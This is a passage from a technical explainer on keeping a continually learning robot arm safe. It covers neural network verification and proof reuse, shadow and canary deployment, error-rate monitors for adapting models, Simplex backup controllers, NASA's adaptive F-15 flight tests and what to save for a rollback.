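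Its makers want to prove that the correction never exceeds 5 mm for readings from 0 to 10 newtons. In a quick calculation, the first term is at most 10 and the second is at least 0, so the difference is at most 10. This bound is too loose because the two terms can't take those values at the same time. The verifier therefore splits the problem at f = 4. Below 4, the second term is zero, so the correction is f, which is less than 4. From 4 upwards, the correction is f − (f − 4), which is 4. The correction therefore never exceeds 4 mm, which proves that it stays within the 5 mm limit.

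This procedure is called branch and bound. The function max(0, z) is a ReLU, a common building block of neural networks. Each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, though good bounds eliminate most of these early. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) note in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a class of problems for which no fast general method is known.

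Network size is therefore the main limit. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks made of ReLUs and similar units. Unlike those units, the attention in a transformer policy doesn't divide into linear pieces.

### Reusing a proof after a small change

An updated network needs a new proof, but a verifier can reuse work from the old one. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool, IVAN, that stores the tree of splits from the earlier proof. If an update moves the bend in the tiny network from 4 to 4.1 newtons, IVAN can start by checking, with the new weights, the two cases that worked before, instead of trying the whole problem first and finding the split again. It also removes splits that helped little and prioritizes those that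 helped most. In the paper's own small example, these changes reduce bound calculations from nine to three.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN mainly on networks whose weights they had rounded to save memory. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as starting afresh on image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast on small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. The largest speedup was 43-fold, from 75.5 seconds to 1.7.

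The advantage shrank as the weights changed more. The table shows the average speed-up on five image classifiers after the researchers altered every weight at random. A value below 1 means reusing the proof was slower than starting again.

| Change to each weight | Lowest speed-up | Highest speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.29 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 0.57 | 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues argue that even the 2% change disturbs a network more than ordinary rounding or fine-tuning does. Training a policy to use a new sense may be a larger change than the fine-tuning they had in mind, so we can't tell from these figures how well reuse would work for the arm. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses another method and similarly concludes that many earlier results no longer carry over after a large modification.

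For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues prove when the old tree is certain to be enough. The total change in that layer's weights must be no larger than

|LB| / (‖C‖ η)

LB is the margin by which the old network passed or failed, C describes how the property combines the outputs, and η is the largest possible size of the signals entering the last layer. If an output is within its limit by 1 mm, the signals are at most 50 in size, and C has length 1, the weights may change by up to 0.02 in total. This could suit a small correction module whose last layer changes occasionally.

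*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a method that starts with the cases most likely to contain a violation. On 1,445 problems, Olive was clearly better than IVAN when a violation existed and about as fast when none did. It would therefore be most useful for rejecting a bad update quickly.

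Elsaleh and colleagues save combinations of ReLU states that an earlier search proved impossible, which makes later searches up to 1.9 times as fast. Reusing them works only for narrower questions about the same network, so it helps with checking many force ranges for one version but not with moving a proof to the next version. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that stores regions of internal signals already proved safe. If the signals in a later query fall inside such a region, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The benefit varied widely between networks, and reuse sometimes slowed verification. The paper's tool, which avoids reuse when it is unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an earlier reuse method.

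Retraining can also be designed to keep the proof valid. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (2024) describes a method that stores a certificate for each proved property and uses it to guide retraining. The certificate records limits for each layer, so an outsider can check it one layer at a time. This is attractive for repeated updates, but the paper's main examples are a small collision-avoidance network and one that recognises handwritten digits.

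### Why a new sensor prevents most reuse

IVAN and Olive require the old and new networks to have the same structure. Force readings add input columns, an encoder and perhaps adapters, so the stored tree contains no splits for the new units. The old proof also covered camera inputs x in a region φ, but the new network receives x and the force readings f together. The verifier must therefore cover every permitted combination of twelve force and torque values for each camera image.

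Careful design can keep part of the old proof valid. With an adapter whose gate starts at zero, the whole proof holds, but only until training opens the gate. A separate module with a fixed limit is more useful. Suppose the frozen policy has been proven never to command a step of more than 5 mm, and the module may add at most 2 mm. The combined step can't exceed 7 mm, however the module learns to use force. Because this bound is a simple sum, it needs no new search, but it covers only the size of a step.

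Even a complete proof for the new network would not guarantee that the robot is safe. Suppose every command moves the gripper at most 5 mm. If the gripper is already touching a soft object that resists with 1 newton per millimetre, a 5 mm command adds 5 newtons of force. The same command adds 50 newtons against a hard object that resists with 10 newtons per millimetre. Several small steps in the same direction can also add up, and a late command can arrive after the object has moved.

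To prove a limit on the arm's force, engineers would need to account for the controller, the delays, the arm's stiffness and everything it may touch. They would also have to show that these assumptions hold on the real bench. For the arm, verification is therefore best suited to small parts with simple limits, such as the correction module, and physical tests are better for the rest.

### Running the new version without control

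After the new version passes its bench tests, it can run in shadow mode beside the old one during ordinary work. It receives the same images and force readings and calculates its own commands, but only the old version moves the arm. The VANE system described earlier uses a similar arrangement.

Shadow mode is an easy way to find slow responses, software crashes and commands beyond a fixed limit. It also shows where the two versions disagree, so people can review those moments. One shift gives hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but neighbouring moments are so similar that the comparisons amount to far fewer independent tests.

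In shadow mode, the old version still chooses the actions. If it pushed a jammed peg with 8 newtons and the new version would have pushed with 18, the recording doesn't contain the force readings that the harder push would have caused. After the first important disagreement, the new version is responding to a situation that its own actions would have changed. Shadow mode can therefore give a reason to reject an update, but it can't show that the update is safe.

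The next stage, called a canary release, gives the new version control over a small part of the work. The workbench arm could start with wooden pegs behind a fence, then work for a few supervised shifts, and only then return to its normal duties. A company with 20 arms could put the new version on one of them first. This limits the damage, but it also limits how much evidence the company collects. If the new version pushes dangerously once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 61% chance that a trial of 500 attempts will include no dangerous pushes.

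Wang and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand which signs will stop the release, narrow the agent's permitted work or restore the old version. Each stage should also require a minimum number of relevant contacts, because a week in which the arm never meets a jammed peg doesn't test the new skill.

### How often the arm can update

The table repeats the earlier calculation, which weighed declining performance against time lost to testing, for the new plan. It again assumes that the success rate falls by 0.2 percentage points a day and that the arm does nothing else during its bench tests. Each row uses a different failure rate that the foam-hand test must rule out.

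| Failure rate to rule out | Attempts per version | Testing time | Best interval between updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,600 | 27 hours | 33 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,300 | 3 days | 55 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31,300 | 22 days | 147 days |

In the last row, testing and declining performance together reduce the arm's output by about 29%. A separate device that limits the force on a hand could avoid most of this loss. Its makers would test it thoroughly once, and the result would hold for each new policy as long as the device, the arm's speed and its load stayed the same. Each new policy would still need a shorter test, because one that triggered frequent emergency stops would be useless.

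A fleet of twenty arms could share the testing and complete 31,300 attempts in 26 hours, and differences between the arms would broaden the evidence. Simulation can supply many more attempts, but Wang and colleagues recommend checking it against physical recordings of the quantities that matter. If a simulator models foam badly, thousands of dangerous contacts could pass as safe.

A robot arm that learns every night has time for perhaps 480 test attempts before morning. That is enough to detect the collapse of an old skill, but not a drop of a few percentage points in its success rate or a rare hard push. If the arm's parameters change every few seconds, no version lasts long enough to test, so its makers can test only the limits around the learning part.

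## Monitoring the agent and returning to a safe state

A policy can get worse after passing its tests, so the arm's owner needs an alarm that works between tests. The owner also needs a way to make the arm safe within a fraction of a second when the alarm goes off, and an older version of the policy to restore afterwards.

### An alarm for a model that keeps changing

Unlike a novelty detector, a risk monitor follows the error rate over time. Schirmer and colleagues designed a risk monitor for models that adapt while in use. If p_k is the version running at step k, and R_k(p_k) is its true error rate on that step's inputs, the monitor follows the running average

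R̄_t = (1/t) Σ R_k(p_k), summed over k = 1, …, t

Each version counts only for the steps in which it was running, so the average describes the changing system as a whole.

The true running error is unknown, so the monitor calculates a lower bound, L_t, that is very probably below it. Because the monitor checks the data after every step, Schirmer and colleagues use a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary confidence limit. The limits in the sequence are looser, so there is only a small chance that any of them will ever rise above the true running error.

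The original model's error rate needs an upper bound, U, because its makers measured it on a limited number of examples. Suppose the arm's detector of seated and jammed pegs misjudged 17 of 1,000 labelled insertions before release. Hoeffding's inequality, with a 2.5% risk of error, adds 4.3 points to the measured 1.7%, so U is 6%. The alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε

where ε is the rise in error that the owner will tolerate. With a tolerance of 4 points, the alarm sounds once L_t passes 10%. In an invented run, the detector misjudges 13% of insertions in service. After 400 insertions the lower bound is only 9%, so the monitor stays silent. After 900 insertions at the same rate, the bound has risen to 10.3% and the alarm sounds.

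The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the risks allowed for the two bounds. Schirmer and colleagues allowed 2.5% for U and 17.5% for L_t, or 20% in total. There is no similar limit on the chance of missing a real failure, so even a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the guarantee.

### Uncertainty in place of labels

Without labels, the monitor can't count errors directly. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty instead, which they define as 1 minus the probability of its most likely answer. Answers above a threshold λ count as uncertain. The error rate then equals

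the share of uncertain answers − the share that are uncertain but right + the share that are confident but wrong

In service, the monitor can measure only the share of answers that are uncertain. It takes the share that are uncertain but right from the original labelled data, and it leaves out the share that are confident but wrong. If 18% of the detector's answers are now uncertain, and 5% were uncertain but right before release, the error rate is at least 13%, before allowing for chance.

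This bound holds only if, averaged over time, the share of answers that are uncertain but right exceeds its original value by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. New lighting could break this assumption by making the detector uncertain about insertions it still classifies correctly, and the monitor might then raise false alarms.

A confidently wrong model's errors make the assumption easier to satisfy but the bound useless. Suppose the detector misjudges 30% of insertions, nearly all with high confidence, and is uncertain about only 6%. The calculated bound is 6% − 5% = 1%, which is true but far too low to trigger the alarm.

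Methods such as Tent train a model to be more certain, which makes confident errors more likely. After each update, the monitor therefore runs the current version on the original labelled examples and chooses the confidence threshold that best separates its right answers from its wrong ones. This helps only with errors that show up on the old examples, so 1,000 recordings of older pegs won't reveal that the detector is confidently wrong about a new kind of jam.

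### How well the monitor worked

Schirmer and colleagues tested the monitor with four adaptation methods, including Tent and CoTTA, and a tolerance of 5 points. On ImageNet photographs with severe added noise, the error rate exceeded the limit from the start, and the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps with every method. Results were similar when a model trained on earlier American school yearbook portraits classified people's gender in later ones. The monitor raised no false alarms on undamaged photographs or on a series of satellite images, where the error rate rose but stayed within the limit.

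A simpler monitor, which treated average uncertainty as if it were the error rate, missed the failure on the portraits with every adaptation method. It also raised a false alarm on undamaged photographs when the model was adapting with CoTTA.

The team also made Tent collapse by setting its learning rate very high. The model soon put every image in the same class, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. This probably worked because the threshold was chosen repeatedly, and a collapsed model is also wrong about most of the labelled examples. But the monitor failed under severe noise with two methods that adapt only a network's last layer, because their uncertainty hardly varied between images. Measuring each image's distance from the nearest class in the network's internal signals gave a much better bound.

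These results come from image classifiers. Each step was a batch of images, so 25 steps could take many hours for an arm making one insertion a minute. The guarantee also assumes independent inputs, but an arm often handles the same batch of pegs for a whole shift. The method is meant to work without labels, but checking its assumption about uncertainty requires them.

### Sudden harm and a few true labels

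A running average reacts slowly after a long period of good work. Suppose the detector has an error rate of 5% for 8,000 insertions and then jumps to 50%. The average passes 10% only after another 1,000 insertions, or almost 17 hours, even with no margin added for chance. If the jump had come after 1,000 insertions instead of 8,000, the average would have passed 10% after another 125.

Restarting the count every day shortens the delay before an alarm but brings a new risk of a false alarm each day. If the allowed risk is 20% per day, the owner could get a false alarm about every five days. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where a late alarm is much worse than a false one, and suggest a looser guarantee for those cases.

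A few true labels would help catch errors that the detector makes with high confidence. Banerjee and Raju (2026), reviewing monitoring methods in *CENTRY*, describe one that combines many machine-made labels with a small number of true ones and still limits false alarms. On the workbench, a person could measure the depth of 20 randomly chosen pegs per shift. If the detector were wrong about 30% of insertions, the chance of finding no errors in 20 pegs would be less than 0.1%. The choice has to be random because checking only low-confidence insertions would miss the high-confidence errors.

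### A simple controller that takes over

An error-rate alarm cannot stop a hard push that has already begun, so engineers handle immediate danger with a second controller, in a design known as the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to test new controllers safely and update them while a system was running. The design combines a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them.

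In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with sorting programs. A fast, unverified program sorts a list, and a short, verified program checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified program sorts the list instead. A robot usually can't check whether a movement is correct, as the sorting checker does, but it can check whether the backup controller could still recover after the movement, and reject the command if not.

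Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range the secondary controller can handle.

The switch has to happen before the limit, because the arm keeps moving while the backup takes over. If the arm presses on an object of stiffness k at speed v, and needs a time τ to stop, the backup must take over at

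F_switch = F_max − kvτ

If an arm moves at 20 millimetres a second against a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, a 0.05-second delay lets the force rise by another 10 newtons after the switch. To keep the force within a 20-newton limit, the backup must therefore take over at 10 newtons. At 200 millimetres a second, the force would rise by 100 newtons. No threshold would be low enough, so the backup has to limit the arm's speed before contact.

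In later systems, the learner also learns from the backup controller. In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the backup controller uses a physical model to calculate a safe action at every moment, takes over when the learner's behaviour becomes unsafe, and supplies corrections for training. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) describes a walking robot that stores the backup controller's successful recoveries in the learner's replay buffer.

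If a good backup steps in 50 times a shift, the arm may have a perfect safety record even as its policy gets steadily worse. *Who Improves the Robot?* therefore calls for separate logs of the actions the policy proposed and those the robot carried out. It also warns that raising an alarm threshold merely to reduce interventions can conceal declining safety.

### NASA's learning F-15

NASA tested a system of this kind on a heavily modified F-15 fighter in 2006. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, describe its goal as helping pilots to control a damaged aircraft without telling the computer what had broken. A conventional controller flew the plane, and three small neural networks added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. Each network was little more than a weighted sum of its inputs. It updated its weights W 80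 times a second according to

ΔW = −G(eB + L|e|W)Δt

where e is the control error, B the network's inputs, G the learning speed and Δt the time step. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero.

Engineers limited the size of the networks' weights and set a dead zone, a range of small errors that the networks ignored. The learning software ran on a research computer with no duplicate, so the worst case was a sudden, sustained command in the wrong direction. The main flight computers monitored the aircraft and could return it to conventional control.

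*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation in which the first monitor reacted too slowly to a wrong pitch command. It triggered at 6 g, six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the aircraft never reached the monitor's limit, so the monitor didn't react.

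The replacement, called a floating limiter, monitored the network's command instead of its effect on the aircraft. It set a window around the command, and the window could move only slowly. The command could change at full speed inside the window, but it reached the edge if it kept moving in one direction. The limiter then slowed the command, stopped the network's learning and started a timer. If the command stayed at the edge for 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returned to conventional control. In the same pitch simulation, the load peaked at about 2.3 g. Bomben and colleagues report that the limiter caused no needless disengagements in normal flying but disengaged the system a few times during aggressive flying.

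The flights simulated two kinds of damage. In one, software changed the movement of the canards, small wings near the nose, to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, measured the phase margin, the extra lag in degrees that a control loop can take before it becomes unstable.

| Canard setting (normal is 1.0) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
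|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

Learning made no difference when the damage was mild but restored most of the margin when it was severe. However, when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the most severe setting, the controller's weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. The controller was responding more and more strongly, which Bosworth warns could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule reduced tracking errors but did not measure stability, so it would not have stopped this increase before oscillations began.

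In the other test, software froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control pitch and roll. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that learning generally improved the response in pitch and in one case reduced unwanted rolling by about 30%. But it also introduced a tendency for the pilot and the aircraft to work against each other in roll. Without learning, one of the two pilots rated precise flying at 4 and 3 for two of the failures, on a ten-point scale where 1 is best. With learning, the same pilot rated roll control at 7 in both cases.

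The cause was the dead zone, a safety measure that limits learning from small errors. One weight in the pitch network had made the roll response worse, and a weight in the roll network could have corrected it. But the roll errors stayed within the dead zone even during the oscillation, so the second weight barely changed. A smaller dead zone would have allowed the correction but also made the networks more sensitive to small errors.

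The pilots' ratings are weak evidence of how much the networks' learning helped, because the pilots were learning too. One pilot rated a frozen stabilator at 6 and 5 on first encountering it and at 3 and 3 on a later date, both times with the networks off. The stability measurements are more convincing because they don't depend on opinion. *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, describes NASA's later work with improved networks.

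The floating limiter is the most useful part of this history for the workbench arm. A similar limit on the correction module would let it make quick adjustments in both directions but stop it from pushing steadily one way. It would also guard against small corrections adding up, which a limit on single commands allows.

### When the backup fails

Software created the F-15's failures, so disengaging the research system gave the pilots back a healthy aircraft. If a tail surface had really jammed, the conventional controller would have had to fly the aircraft with it jammed. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that Simplex handles software faults well but may not work after physical ones, because these change how the system moves, and the backup may no longer suit it. Learning is most attractive after such a change, which is also when the backup is least reliable. For the arm, heavier fingers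 could lengthen the stopping distance enough to make the old switching threshold unsafe.

A backup can also fail together with the policy if both depend on the same sensor. Suppose the backup opens the gripper when a finger sensor reads more than 10 newtons. If that sensor sticks at zero, the policy tightens the grip and the backup doesn't trigger. In their survey of world models, Wang and colleagues describe how components that share data can fail for the same reason. The arm's backup should use motor currents or a separate force switch, and it should stop the arm when the finger reading is missing or frozen.

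Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on time. A backup that shares a processor with the policy could miss its deadline when the policy overloads that processor, and one that runs on a remote server could lose its connection. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) criticizes some earlier robot learning systems for depending on remote computers, which limits where the robots can work.

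Even a working backup needs a safe state to return to. If the arm has trapped someone's hand, stopping the arm keeps up the pressure, while opening the gripper could drop a heavy object on the hand. Slowly reversing the last movement may be best in that case, but the same response could break a peg that is half inserted at an angle. Engineers therefore have to choose and test a response for each kind of contact. *SafeLoop* (2026) leaves more of this choice to learning. It predicts hazards to the robot and nearby objects, and a learned program can decide to return the arm to an earlier safe position. Such a program may suit more situations than a fixed rule, but its mistakes are harder to rule out.

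### What to save for a rollback

*SafeLoop* calls this movement a rollback, but the word more often means restoring an earlier, tested version of the software. Restoring the software takes longer than moving the arm back, but it removes a policy that would cause more dangerous situations, whereas moving the arm ends only the current one.

The weights are only part of what determines how the arm behaves.

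| What to save | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Weights of the policy and any adapters | Nobody can restore the old behaviour |
| Sensor calibration and the scales of inputs and outputs | The same weights produce different movements |
| Controller stiffness and force limits | The same movement produces a different force |
| Alarm thresholds and the labelled examples behind them | The monitor judges the old version by the new one's limits |
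| Stored notes and planner instructions | The planner repeats an instruction that caused the problem |
| Software versions and a list of the fitted hardware | Nobody can tell whether the old version still suits the arm |

NASA's F-15 project kept the networks' learning speeds, dead zones and weight limits in separate configuration files, so engineers could change how the networks behaved without changing the program. A record of the program's version alone would therefore not have identified the system that flew. The research computer also recorded the networks' signals whenever they were active and logged the time of each mode change.

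Larson and colleagues describe a check that would also suit a restored version. The developer supplied test inputs with their expected outputs, and engineers reran them each time they moved the software to a new computer. They accepted small differences because the aircraft's data connection rounded the numbers. With each version, the arm's makers could save the inputs from 100 recorded moments and the movements that version produced. Rerunning these inputs after a rollback would take seconds and would reveal a missing adapter or a wrong scale before the arm moved.

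### What restoring the weights leaves behind

After a rollback, the restored policy starts from whatever situation the bad one left, such as a cracked cup or a jammed peg. That situation may be unlike anything in the restored policy's tests, so a person should clear the bench and return the arm to a normal starting position before the policy runs.

The data that the bad version recorded also remain after a rollback. Suppose it recorded 500 insertions a day for three days, and its detector labelled many jams as "seated". If the next update trains on those 1,500 recordings, the fault may return. Engineers can identify the recordings by the model version in the log. Because a risk monitor reacts late, they should set aside everything recorded since the arm last passed a test, not only the data recorded after the alarm. They can still use the recordings to study the failure, and return them to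 training once someone has corrected the labels. In a fleet, they also have to find any copies of the recordings that other arms have already learned from.

Before rolling back, the owner can quickly check whether the policy caused the problem by running the old version on a few standard pegs. If the old version fails too, the fault probably lies in a sensor, the gripper or the room, and restoring the old weights would discard useful learning without fixing the fault. Whether or not the old version fails, the owner should stop further learning until someone finds the cause.

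### When the old version no longer fits

An old version of the policy can be unsafe to run even if it is preserved exactly, because the hardware may have changed since it was tested. The camera-only policy is an obvious version to keep because it has the longest record, but that record comes from an arm without sensors on its fingers. Even replacing one sensor with another of the same type can affect performance, as the pen-turning policy in *DexSkin* showed.

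The owner should record which hardware each saved version passed its tests on. After any change to the fingers, cameras or sensors, the owner should test the fallback version again, even if nobody expects to need it. Repeating the 300 attempts at old tasks would take five hours. Keeping the old fingers so that they can be refitted is an easier alternative, provided someone recalibrates the cameras afterwards.

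*Who Improves the Robot?* similarly recommends checking the whole safety system after any change to the policy, the monitor or the backup controller, with missed detections, delays and the ability to recover tested together. This includes restoring an old policy. If the old policy moves the arm faster than the version it replaces, for instance, the force at which the backup takes over may be too high. If no saved policy fits the current hardware, the arm should stay switched off until a compatible policy has passed its tests.
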